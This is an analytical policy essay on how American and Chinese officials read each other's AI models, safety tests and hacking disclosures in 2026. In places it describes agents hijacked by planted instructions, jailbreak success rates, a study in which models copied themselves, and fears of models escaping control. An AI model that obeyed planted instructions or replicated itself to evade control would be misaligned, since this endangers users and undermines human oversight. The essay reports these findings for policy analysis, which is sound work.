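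This history gives an American analyst good reason to start with a higher estimate of hostile use. When 360 announces that an AI agent has found thousands of flaws, the analyst will want to know who received the list before the makers of the affected products did. The analyst can't infer the answer for any new project from this history, and most Chinese security researchers have no known link to spying.

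### What American testers measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models itself. It can do this because Chinese developers usually release their models' weights, the files anyone needs to run a model on their own computers.

| Model and date | What CAISI measured | Main result on ability |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Performance, cost, security, political content, adoption | The best American model solved over 20% more hacking and programming tasks |
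| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Performance, political content, adoption | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Performance, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Performance, hacking, safeguards | Hacking skills like those of an American model released four months earlier |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | Hacking, safeguards | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

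The first of these evaluations was presented in the most political language. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

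CAISI's tests support a warning to customers, but the word "adversary" comes from American policy, not from the results. The agents' vulnerability to hijacking looks more like weak engineering than a hostile plan, because it endangers anyone who uses them, including people in China, and criminals from any country can exploit it.

CAISI came closer to measuring a state's purpose when it tested political content, since Chinese regulations require models to follow the Party's line. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models. But when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, only 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A government trying to influence foreigners would presumably want more agreement in foreign languages than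 in Chinese, so this result fits domestic censorship better.

Later evaluations focused more on capability. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were not public. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results. American officials therefore have a reason to prefer their own measurements to a Chinese company's, whatever they think of its motives. CAISI (2026) also published a finding that favoured the Chinese company Zhipu, whose GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models.

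The joint study *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never used one to gain full control of the program, while the best models did so with about 20. It completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison measures skill, not how safe each product was to release.

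The assessment contains nothing about what Moonshot or the Chinese government wanted, but it came out during a dispute about their intentions. A day earlier, Johnson (2026) had reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly training Kimi K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* then presented the weak hacking results as support for the accusation. Training on another model's answers might well leave gaps in a model's skills, but so might a smaller budget or a decision to train for other work.

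### From the company to the Party

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed models from seven Chinese developers. Remler, who used to lead AI policy in a State Department office, wants officials to judge these models by what they can do instead of how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a hacking campaign unaided is a threat even if an American model is better at it.

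The argument so far is about capability and uses CAISI's finding on hijacked agents. Remler's argument about intent rests on Chinese law and politics. Remler says the "most significant risks" come from the political system that builds the models. A 2017 law requires all organisations and citizens to help with intelligence work, and Remler concludes from this that any Chinese company can function as an instrument of the state. The law is a good reason to doubt that a company could refuse a request from the security services, but it doesn't establish that they have made one. Because the law applies equally to every Chinese model, no test result could weaken this argument.

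Some of the American reasoning would treat almost any Chinese policy as a threat. Remler takes China's eagerness to spread its models abroad as evidence of how firmly the Party controls them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP reached a similar view in November, after a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese models by American companies, including DoorDash and Airbnb. They called open release a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and cited reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best models as a sign of how that dependence could harm them. Both fears may be justified, but if an analyst would see a threat whether China released or withheld its models, China's choice is weak evidence of what it wants.

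The claims about copying also grew stronger as they moved from the agencies to Congress. In a joint advisory that September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six developers of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness does not mean that the government ordered the extraction. Two months later the committee chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They had received classified briefings, so they may have had better evidence than the public advisory contains.

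The House report does include evidence of danger that doesn't depend on Beijing's intentions. An American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Hackers who broke into South Korean banks that autumn reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anyone could have downloaded the tool and the model, so the attack is evidence that hacking tools are spreading, but it doesn't establish who was responsible.

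American officials have acted on these concerns. An October order banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) describes the House report as a warning to private companies too. Remler is more moderate than *Red Lines* might suggest, arguing in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests.

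### Chinese safety research and its American readers

Chinese institutions also publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave models from Meta and Alibaba the tools to operate a computer and instructed them to copy themselves. The system built on Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's in 90%. Pan and colleagues noted that OpenAI and Google had rated this risk as low for their own, more capable models, and called for international cooperation.

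The title overstates what the experiment showed. The models already had access to their own files, whereas a model escaping from a company would have to obtain its files, find another computer and keep it running. Still, the study is hard to dismiss as propaganda, because the Chinese model gave the more worrying result.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a broader report in July 2025. Its researchers tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. They set a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, worked with the laboratory on the framework behind the tests, and in November 2025 Concordia began publishing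 its own comparisons of risks from Chinese and Western models.

Some Americans in the industry noticed the Shanghai report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed it in the newsletter *Import AI* and concluded that Chinese researchers worry about much the same dangers as Western ones. There is much less sign of interest from officials. CAISI's published summaries on DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM don't refer to any Chinese safety evaluation, perhaps because its job is to test models, not to review other people's tests.

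Remler is sceptical of Chinese AI regulation, calling it "not about safety in the Western sense" and an instrument of political control, and citing a 2025 Chinese safety framework that lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. The same framework also covers loss of control and help with biological and chemical weapons, which Western laboratories test for too. A government can want to censor its models and also fear losing control of them, so the censorship is poor evidence that the fear is insincere.

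### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot gave American readers more concrete evidence in October 2026. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, it said it had removed hacking material from the model's training data and later training exercises while keeping general programming skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid open releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the removal.

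The removal doubled the model's failure rate on that test, from 9.5% to 19%. But Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%. Moonshot therefore released a much better hacking tool than its last one, though a weaker one than it could have. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 had come out in June, so the Chinese model was still some months behind the best American ones, as Moonshot's stated aim implies.

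For a suspicious American, Moonshot's decision is better evidence that the company wanted to keep hacking tools from the public than that it would keep them from the state. Moonshot gave up some performance that customers might have paid for, which makes the decision more informative than a statement of good intentions. It also did so for a model it was about to give away, from which users could easily have removed safeguards added afterwards. However, the comparison shows that Moonshot had made a stronger version. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't check what happened to the stronger one or whether anyone in the Chinese government received it.

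A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. Baptista reports that the draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. An American could read the proposal as an effort to stop dangerous tools from spreading, and one who remembered the 2021 rule could also read it as a way to keep knowledge of useful flaws in China.

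American officials have given no public sign that Moonshot's decision reassured them. Four weeks after the announcement, the House chairmen wrote that "PRC developers are making increasingly powerful cyber capabilities freely available". That was true of Kimi K3.1 Pro even after the removal, which may explain why the decision had so little effect on them. Officials who care about what a downloaded model can do have more reason to notice the rise from 33% to 81% than the fall from 90.5%.

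### How the two sides compare

American readers have better evidence about capability than Chinese readers do, because they can run Chinese models themselves. Chinese readers can't run Mythos, so they have to rely on what Anthropic, its partners and the press report about it.

| | Chinese readers of American work | American readers of Chinese work |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence on capability | Published scores and demonstrations | Their own tests of downloaded models |
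| Main evidence on the state's role | Export controls and exclusion from Project Glasswing | The intelligence law, the 48-hour rule and past hacking |
| Complaint about how models are released | Closed models protect a monopoly | Open models create dependence |
| Evidence that gets little weight | Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Chinese safety tests and Moonshot's removal of hacking data |

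Officials on both sides are quick to link a company to its government. Chen Yixin did so in a single sentence about American models, and the House chairmen did so by writing that Chinese developers "answer to Beijing". The Americans have a stronger basis for this, since China has published laws that compel companies to cooperate and the Tianfu Cup case suggests that its hackers have benefited from private research. But Chinese officials have some basis too, since the United States used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

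The two countries differ most in how they treat each other's findings about loss of control. *Qiushi* published a warning, probably based on American test results, about models escaping human control. American officials had a Chinese finding on the same danger almost two years earlier, from the Fudan study, but their public documents on Chinese AI concentrate on hacking, copying, censorship and dependence.

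## Do these readings amount to a belief in hostile intent?

An official who calls a foreign AI model a threat may be describing what the model can do or what the other government plans. The official may also want something, such as access, money or a better bargain. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Chinese officials feared American hacking models mainly for their abilities, and that suspicion of American motives came mostly from exclusion, export controls and hostile statements. American distrust of China's intentions predated the Chinese models that American officials tested.

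### What leaders and intelligence services pay attention to

In *Knowing the Adversary*, Keren Yarhi-Milo examined how governments judged their rivals' long-term aims in three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under President Carter and again during Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

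Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. They might look at its military strength, or at costly actions such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty. The third explanation, her own, is selective attention, which predicts that leaders and intelligence services will look at different things. She checked whether judgements changed when each explanation predicted they would, then whether officials had cited the corresponding kind of evidence in their papers.

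Intelligence services mostly counted weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they tended to assume that a country that wasn't ready didn't yet mean to fight. American estimates of the Soviet Union were sometimes circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict its forces, then used the predicted forces to infer its intentions.

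Leaders relied more on vivid experience, above all on meeting the other side. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, which Hitler could have given whatever he intended. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped transform his view of the Soviet Union. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, said he had to allow that Carter might understand Brezhnev better than the analysts did, because Carter had met him.

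Costly actions did matter, but officials disagreed about what they meant. The invasion of Afghanistan drastically changed Carter's view of the Soviets, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought they were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never revised his belief that they were expansionist, despite Gorbachev's concessions. Yarhi-Milo also found that whether weapons were offensive or defensive had little effect on leaders' judgements, which counts against Jervis's theory. Even if a laboratory could prove that its hacking research was defensive, a foreign leader might not pay much attention.

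A system card is abstract, technical evidence, which leaders in these cases tended to neglect and intelligence services tended to use. If the pattern holds for AI, a published hacking score is more likely to influence a security ministry than a president. A story about a model escaping from its test environment is more vivid and may reach higher levels of government.

Yarhi-Milo didn't try to establish which judgements were correct. All three of her cases involve democracies judging the intentions of dictatorships, because the records available from dictatorships were too thin to study in the same way. Applying her findings to Beijing therefore means guessing that Chinese institutions behave like British and American ones.

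### People see what they expect

Jervis had argued earlier that people fit new information into what they already believe. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes his phrase that they "perceive what they expect to be there". He thought this was often reasonable, since nobody could make sense of ambiguous evidence without some theory of what it meant. The danger is that officials treat evidence that fits their view as confirming it, without asking whether it would fit the opposite view equally well.

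A well-known example is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles suggested that it needed the men as workers, and said he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs. He would presumably have seen an increase in Soviet forces as a threat too.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether costly signals overcome this kind of resistance, using two survey experiments on members of the American public about relations with Iran. Reassuring signals were most likely to increase trust among people who had needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed people further apart.

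Different starting beliefs alone wouldn't produce that result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hawk thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival is hostile, and a dove thinks there is a 30% chance. The rival then gives up a useful weapon. If both think a peaceful state is twice as likely to do this as a hostile one, the hawk's estimate falls to about 54% and the dove's to about 18%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36. But if the hawk thinks a hostile state would be just as likely to do it, as a trick, the hawk stays at 70% and the gap grows to 52 points. In the earlier example of an analyst weighing three clues about a rival, the analyst had fixed views about what each clue meant, but real readers disagree about that as well.

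Threats may also be more convincing than reassurance. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression, but didn't take the withdrawal of even a large part as credible evidence of goodwill. A laboratory that publishes one alarming result and several reassuring ones could leave foreign readers more worried than before.

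There is less research on AI itself, and it concerns threats more than tests. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and the British public about nuclear threats backed by an automated launch system. In a scenario where Russia invades Estonia, automation could make a Russian threat more credible. The paper also predicted that explicit nuclear threats would make people feel less safe and want more military spending than ambiguous ones would. But the results are weak evidence of how officials would read a system card, because a company that reports a hacking test usually isn't trying to frighten anyone, unlike a government that automates its nuclear launch.

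Most of these surveys were of ordinary citizens with no access to intelligence. Officials know more, but Weinberger and Vance knew a great deal and neither changed his mind.

### Six explanations for official alarm

Officials may be alarmed because they have inferred hostile intent, but there are at least five other explanations. Each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
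|---|---|---|
| Belief in hostile intent | Officials voice the same fear in private, cite the rival's plans and pay for defences against that rival | Calm internal records |
| Prudent planning against a capability | Defences against anyone's model, including models made at home | Claims about the rival's plans |
| Resentment at being shut out | Complaints about access, which ease when access improves | Equal alarm about tools that anyone can get |
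| Bargaining before a summit | Alarm grows as talks approach, comes with demands and fades afterwards | Alarm that starts long before the talks or outlasts them |
| Budget-seeking at home | The agencies that would gain money or powers are the loudest | Agencies with nothing to gain agree |
| Propaganda | Public accusations with few private precautions | Expensive precautions taken in secret |

An official who sincerely fears a model also has good reason to raise it at a summit and to ask for a larger budget, so more than one explanation can be true.

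China's response to Claude Mythos fits prudent planning well. In August, Bloomberg's sources described a fear of what such models could do, which OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises. Chen Yixin's article likewise alleged no attack. China's draft export rules from October would also restrict its own flaw-finding tools, which makes more sense if officials fear the spread of the technology.

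Chinese officials may also expect attacks because their own side prepares to launch them. Martin mentions leaked technical documents that appear to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure. A government that practises such attacks can imagine a rival doing the same without reading a test report.

Resentment at exclusion explains these readings almost as well. Chinese market analysts complained about access in April, and officials did in August. But resentment can't explain everything, because Chinese companies had done without Claude for years, and officials responsible for critical infrastructure would not have worried about a product that does nothing alarming.

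The timing gives some support to the bargaining explanation. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported the private anxiety on August 4, weeks before Xi Jinping was due to meet Donald Trump. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report on August 31, when officials expected AI talks before the summit planned for September 24. Chen's article appeared eleven days before the planned summit. The sanctions officials were drafting also depended on what Washington did, as one would expect of a bargaining threat.

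Some of the concern came earlier, though. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported on July 8 that the authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to discuss limits on foreign access and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Worry about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for these measures. Chinese companies would lose foreign customers under the limits, so adopting them would be stronger evidence of alarm than a speech. But the limits would protect Chinese technology from foreigners and would not stop an attack by Mythos.

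Chen also had a budget motive. In Cowhig's translation, he calls for China to speed up work on a system to prevent and control AI security risks, and his ministry would expect a part in running it. He had a foreign audience in mind too. Martin notes that Chen described AI as an "international public good" and wanted it to help poorer countries catch up, a position that supports Beijing's case against American controls. Pure propaganda is a weaker explanation of the early response, because Xinhua could have presented Mythos as an American weapon in July and didn't.

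The record is better evidence of fear than of a settled belief that the United States planned to attack. The August question about why China couldn't use Mythos suggests suspicion of American motives, but officials who wanted access would have asked it too.

### How the main cases compare

The table gives seven cases rough grades on three of these tests. A high grade for timing means the alarm appeared when officials had little else to gain from it. The last column grades the evidence that officials believed the other side had hostile plans, whether or not they were right.

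| Who was reading what | Private alarm | Costly response | Timing | Belief in hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force intelligence on a Soviet beam weapon, 1970s | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Soviet leaders on Star Wars, 1983–87 | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Soviet biological weapons officials on the US, after 1969 | Moderate | Moderate | Unknown | Moderate |
| Russia on laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | Unknown | None found | Weak | Weak |
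| Chinese officials on Mythos, 2026 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Chinese officials on loss of control, 2026 | Moderate | Weak | Moderate | None found |
| US officials on Chinese AI models, 2025–26 | Unknown | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

George Keegan spent years pressing the beam weapon claim inside the government before he went public, which is strong evidence that he was sincere. The expensive response is weak evidence of belief because the armed services were already developing lasers. His office also had an interest in larger budgets. The president and the CIA rejected the story, so only one part of the government held the belief.

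On Star Wars, the Soviet arms industry commission's agenda was much calmer than Soviet speeches. The Soviet programmes of 1985 were expensive but mostly repackaged existing projects. Complaining about the research was also useful in arms talks, which is why timing gets a weak grade. The Soviets worried about how a later president might use a shield, which was a concern about capability.

Ken Alibek's memoir gets only a moderate grade for private alarm because it is evidence of what the Soviet programme's staff believed, not what its leaders believed. The programme expanded enormously, but a government that simply wanted biological weapons would also have expanded it. Nobody can grade the timing while the military archives stay closed.

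Russia's complaint about Ukraine has the weakest support. The partnership with the Pentagon dated from 2005, so the laboratories' existence doesn't explain why the accusation became so prominent just after the invasion. A state risks little by proposing a resolution at the Security Council, and what Russian officials said in private is unknown.

For Mythos, the evidence of private alarm comes from anonymous sources. The evidence of a costly response is an industry alliance, a rival product and measures that were still under discussion in July. The timing of the complaints is mixed evidence, since they began in April but grew louder before the summit.

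Loss of control is a useful contrast. Party journals written partly for officials at home took the danger seriously, and the long essay in *Qiushi* appeared two months after the date set for the summit. The timing grade is not higher because the subject also suits Chinese diplomacy. The practical response was modest because the new governance framework, as Martin points out, is guidance rather than law. The last grade reflects the fact that the Chinese texts blamed no rival for the danger.

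American suspicion of Chinese models gets a strong grade for timing because it lasted for years, both with and without a summit. American chip export controls are a response to Chinese AI in general, and they cost American companies sales in China. Banning DeepSeek from federal civilian systems cost much less. The overall grade might be strong if the classified briefings match what members of Congress say in public.

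### Did test results change minds by themselves?

On the same day, Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking skills and the list of companies that could use it. Chinese readers therefore learned of the test results and their own exclusion together, so their reaction doesn't show how much each one mattered to them. Other cases offer rough comparisons.

The Pentagon sponsored the 2016 hacking contest that Chinese institutions copied, yet there is no sign that Chinese officials publicly treated it as proof of a plan to attack. But the machines that competed in Las Vegas were far weaker than Mythos, and relations between the two governments were better then.

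Hostile statements have drawn direct replies. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry hit back after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. The ministry was answering a policy proposal, whereas the GeekPark article that ChinaTalk collected responded sympathetically to the disclosure itself.

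The American cases support the same conclusion. Officials inferred the intentions of Chinese developers mainly from Chinese law and past hacking, and test results seldom changed their view. They held both Kimi K3's weak scores and its successor's strong scores against Moonshot, and gave the company no visible credit for removing hacking data. Jervis would have predicted this, although the remaining hacking ability also gave officials a sound reason for their judgment.

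The best counterargument comes from Yarhi-Milo's work on intelligence services. In autumn 1936, British military intelligence began to see Germany's aims as more hostile when it realised that German rearmament was heading for superiority and not just parity. A series of AI test results could likewise lead a security ministry to see a rival's aims as more hostile, even without any exclusion or insult. Counting bombers is different from reading scores for a commercial product, but the difference may matter less to an analyst whose job is to follow capabilities.

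Attack-skill results probably raised estimates of the danger, but the belief that it was aimed at China came mostly from other conduct. The signals also arrived together. In an analysis of costly signals in AI, CSET warns that simultaneous signals can contradict each other, and that officials may misread them if they lack the context to judge a technology. For example, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos could look like caution to an American reader and exclusion to a Chinese one.

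### What the evidence can't settle

Much of the evidence for private alarm in Beijing comes from one Bloomberg report. OODA Loop, The Standard and The Next Web all relayed it, so their articles do not independently confirm what its anonymous sources said.

Censorship makes public calm hard to interpret as well. Chinese newspapers might say little about a threat because officials aren't worried, or because officials don't want to admit the country is vulnerable. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) describes growing limits on foreign access to Chinese databases and quotes the historian Odd Arne Westad, who judged in 2023 that insights into Beijing's decisions were harder to get than at any time in the previous 50 years. The article adds that conditions in the early 1960s were far worse.

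The strongest evidence on either side may be in closed archives. One official's papers changed historians' understanding of the Soviet response to Star Wars, and comparable Chinese records from 2026 could show that leaders were much calmer or much more frightened than Chen.

Researchers can't rerun April 2026 with Chinese banks among Anthropic's partners, but they could approximate that comparison with a survey experiment. Every respondent would see the same hacking results, and the survey would vary only who got access, whether export controls followed, and what the company's chief executive said about China. The experiment would still depend on finding Chinese security officials willing to answer honestly.

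## Which disclosure practices could reduce alarm?

Rival states seem to judge a country's intentions more by things like its export controls and past hacking, which a laboratory can't change, than by test scores. A laboratory does choose what to publish, whom to tell first, which software makers to help and when. Nobody has tested whether any of these choices calms a foreign security ministry. The evidence comes from past misreadings, mathematical models and experiments on other kinds of signal, so the case for each practice is partly guesswork.

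### What goes into the report

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test a model with and without its safeguards and report both results. They had regulators in mind, but a foreign analyst could also use the results. The test without safeguards shows roughly what the developer, its government or a thief could do with the model, while the test with safeguards is closer to what an ordinary customer could do.

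Their own small study of models from 2024 shows how much a single result can leave out. As a stand-in for dangerous ability, they used accuracy on about 400 multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant chemistry, which models almost never refuse to answer. To test compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would have thought the two models equally easy to misuse.

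A laboratory that tests a model without safeguards must protect that version from theft. Publishing the result can also increase alarm abroad. The higher score, from the model without safeguards, will make the headlines, and a suspicious government will assume that the other side's military uses that version. If the laboratory is willing, its report could state who has access to the unrestricted version.

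Stating the limits of a test takes almost no effort. The UK AI Security Institute did so when it noted that its simulated network had no defenders. But the Pentagon's caveat about the Chinese microsatellite had little effect, and Mythos's 83% score circulated without an explanation of the test. A laboratory could put the score and the test's main limit in the same sentence, so that anyone who quotes the score alone has to cut the limit deliberately.

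Laboratories already withhold details that would help attackers. Anthropic did so in April because more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) described the restricted release as in many respects what security researchers had long urged. But outsiders then can't check most of the claims.

A rival can learn a great deal from some results that don't help attackers. Anthropic's Mythos model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous best model produced two. This comparison shows a rival how quickly the technology is advancing, but withholding it would be hard to justify because voters and regulators ought to know it too.

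Boasts of national advantage are easier to leave out because defenders don't need them, but a company may want them for its domestic audience. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk jokingly interpreted the Mythos announcement as a message to the Trump administration that Anthropic was too important to national security to shut out. A Chinese analyst who reads an announcement that way is unlikely to see it as a warning meant for everyone.

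### Whom to tell first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), written after interviews with 66 experts, proposes a confidential route for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. The proposal is adapted from coordinated vulnerability disclosure for software flaws. Whoever discovers such a capability would tell a coordinator, preferably in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious the report is and pass it to agencies and companies that can act on it. This would give defenders time before attackers learn of the capability or obtain a model that has it.

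They illustrate the process with an invented case:

1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator.
2. The coordinator alerts CISA, the American agency for civilian cyber defence, which confirms the result and informs the National Security Council.
3. The developer tightens its security, and federal agencies use the model to find flaws for repair.
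4. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

Americans would welcome that outcome. But a Chinese analyst who learned of the arrangement early would see a company secretly telling its government about a new way to break into power stations. Chinese analysts could reasonably distrust an American coordinator, just as some American analysts distrust China's 48-hour rule. O'Brien and colleagues think a coordinator outside government may be possible. It might look less threatening, but it would have less authority over the agencies that have to respond.

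O'Brien and colleagues also list ways for the United States to reassure others. It could warn foreign governments that might be affected by the capability, and give credible evidence that it won't turn the capability into a weapon. Their example of such evidence is the yearly declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has done little to calm governments that were already suspicious.

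A laboratory can also pair a public report with a confidential one. In Ding's worked example, adding a confidential channel cut pursuit after a public warning from about 61% to 8%, provided nothing leaked. As a minimum when full publication would be dangerous, Bowen and colleagues suggest that the company tell the public only whether the model crossed a danger threshold, and that a government institute receive the full results and write a public summary. Reporting only that result hides the size of the developer's lead, but a suspicious reader may assume the worst.

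Companies may hesitate to use a confidential channel. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies worried that government leaks could expose their trade secrets. Testers might also face prosecution if a model worked out classified nuclear information.

### Helping software makers in the rival country

Including Chinese software makers in coordinated vulnerability disclosure would answer the complaint that Project Glasswing defended one side first. It would also be a fairly convincing signal of defensive intent, because a laboratory that reports a flaw in a Chinese product gives up a possible way to attack China.

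It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told Chinese makers about flaws that Mythos found in their products. According to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by November 2 and knew of repairs for 629. Its list of CVEs (the standard public labels for known flaws) names products used worldwide, such as Linux and OpenSSL, but none that plainly comes from a Chinese company. Most of the affected projects stay anonymous until a disclosure period ends, so some could be Chinese. The dashboard also covers only open-source software, so it omits any closed products that Chinese companies sell.

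The same figures show how a backlog of unreported flaws can look like a stockpile. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to the software's maintainers. Anthropic attributes the delay to the human work each report requires. Some of the remaining flaws were already known or unlikely to be fixed, but a foreign analyst can't tell how many an attacker could use.

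Anthropic partly addresses this problem with a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a code that anyone with the original text can recalculate, but that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text. Anthropic publishes a hash for each finding first and the details later, so outsiders can check the details against the original hash and see how many listed findings Anthropic has yet to explain. However, they can't tell from the ledger what Anthropic has left out. It had 7,349 entries in November, by which time the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws.

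The main danger of including Chinese makers is that the 48-hour rule would require them to report the flaws to their government, perhaps long before users had installed a fix. However, the rule also applies to foreign companies that do business in China, so excluding Chinese makers wouldn't keep every important flaw from the ministry. A lab could reduce the risk by sending a suggested fix with each report, which would leave less time for anyone to exploit the flaw.

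It is uncertain how much reassurance this would provide. Another reader commented on ChinaTalk that people in China took the Glasswing exclusion more as a market signal than as a security concern. According to the reader, it had left utilities and banks looking for domestic alternatives, which Chinese security companies were eager to sell. One comment is weak evidence, but it fits the way 360 marketed its own agent. If the reader is right, ending the exclusion would mean that Anthropic took business from some Chinese companies.

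### When to publish

If a laboratory publishes on dates fixed in advance, readers have less reason to suspect that it timed a result for a summit or a share sale. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for regular contact. It let its members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite it in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* as a way to create predictable contact between rival militaries. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so predictable contact didn't prevent relations from getting worse.

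A regular schedule also makes a missing report easier to notice. Flerov drew the right conclusion from the disappearance of American fission papers, but a foreign analyst might misread a delay caused by staff shortages. If the schedule leaves the laboratory no choice about whether to publish, readers could become less suspicious of its motives but, as in Ding's model, more eager to catch up.

If a foreign government gets advance notice of a report, attackers who hear about the notice may start looking for the flaws themselves. To reduce that risk, the notice could give the report's date and general subject without naming the affected products.

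### Methods that rivals could share

Foreign experts may be more likely to believe a report if they helped design its format or the method for checking it. Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could work on together. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

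They judged verification and shared protocols to be less difficult than the other areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. It mostly confirms what a developer has already stated, although an inspector might learn other things in the process. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or common rules for what a safety report should contain, mainly record what both sides already know.

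Cooperating on infrastructure or evaluations is harder. Rivals could hide back doors in shared computers and software, or use them to build stronger models. Joint evaluations could reveal techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some models. A developer who wants a model that is better at hacking could also use the score on a hacking test as a target. Tests for false or biased content carry less risk.

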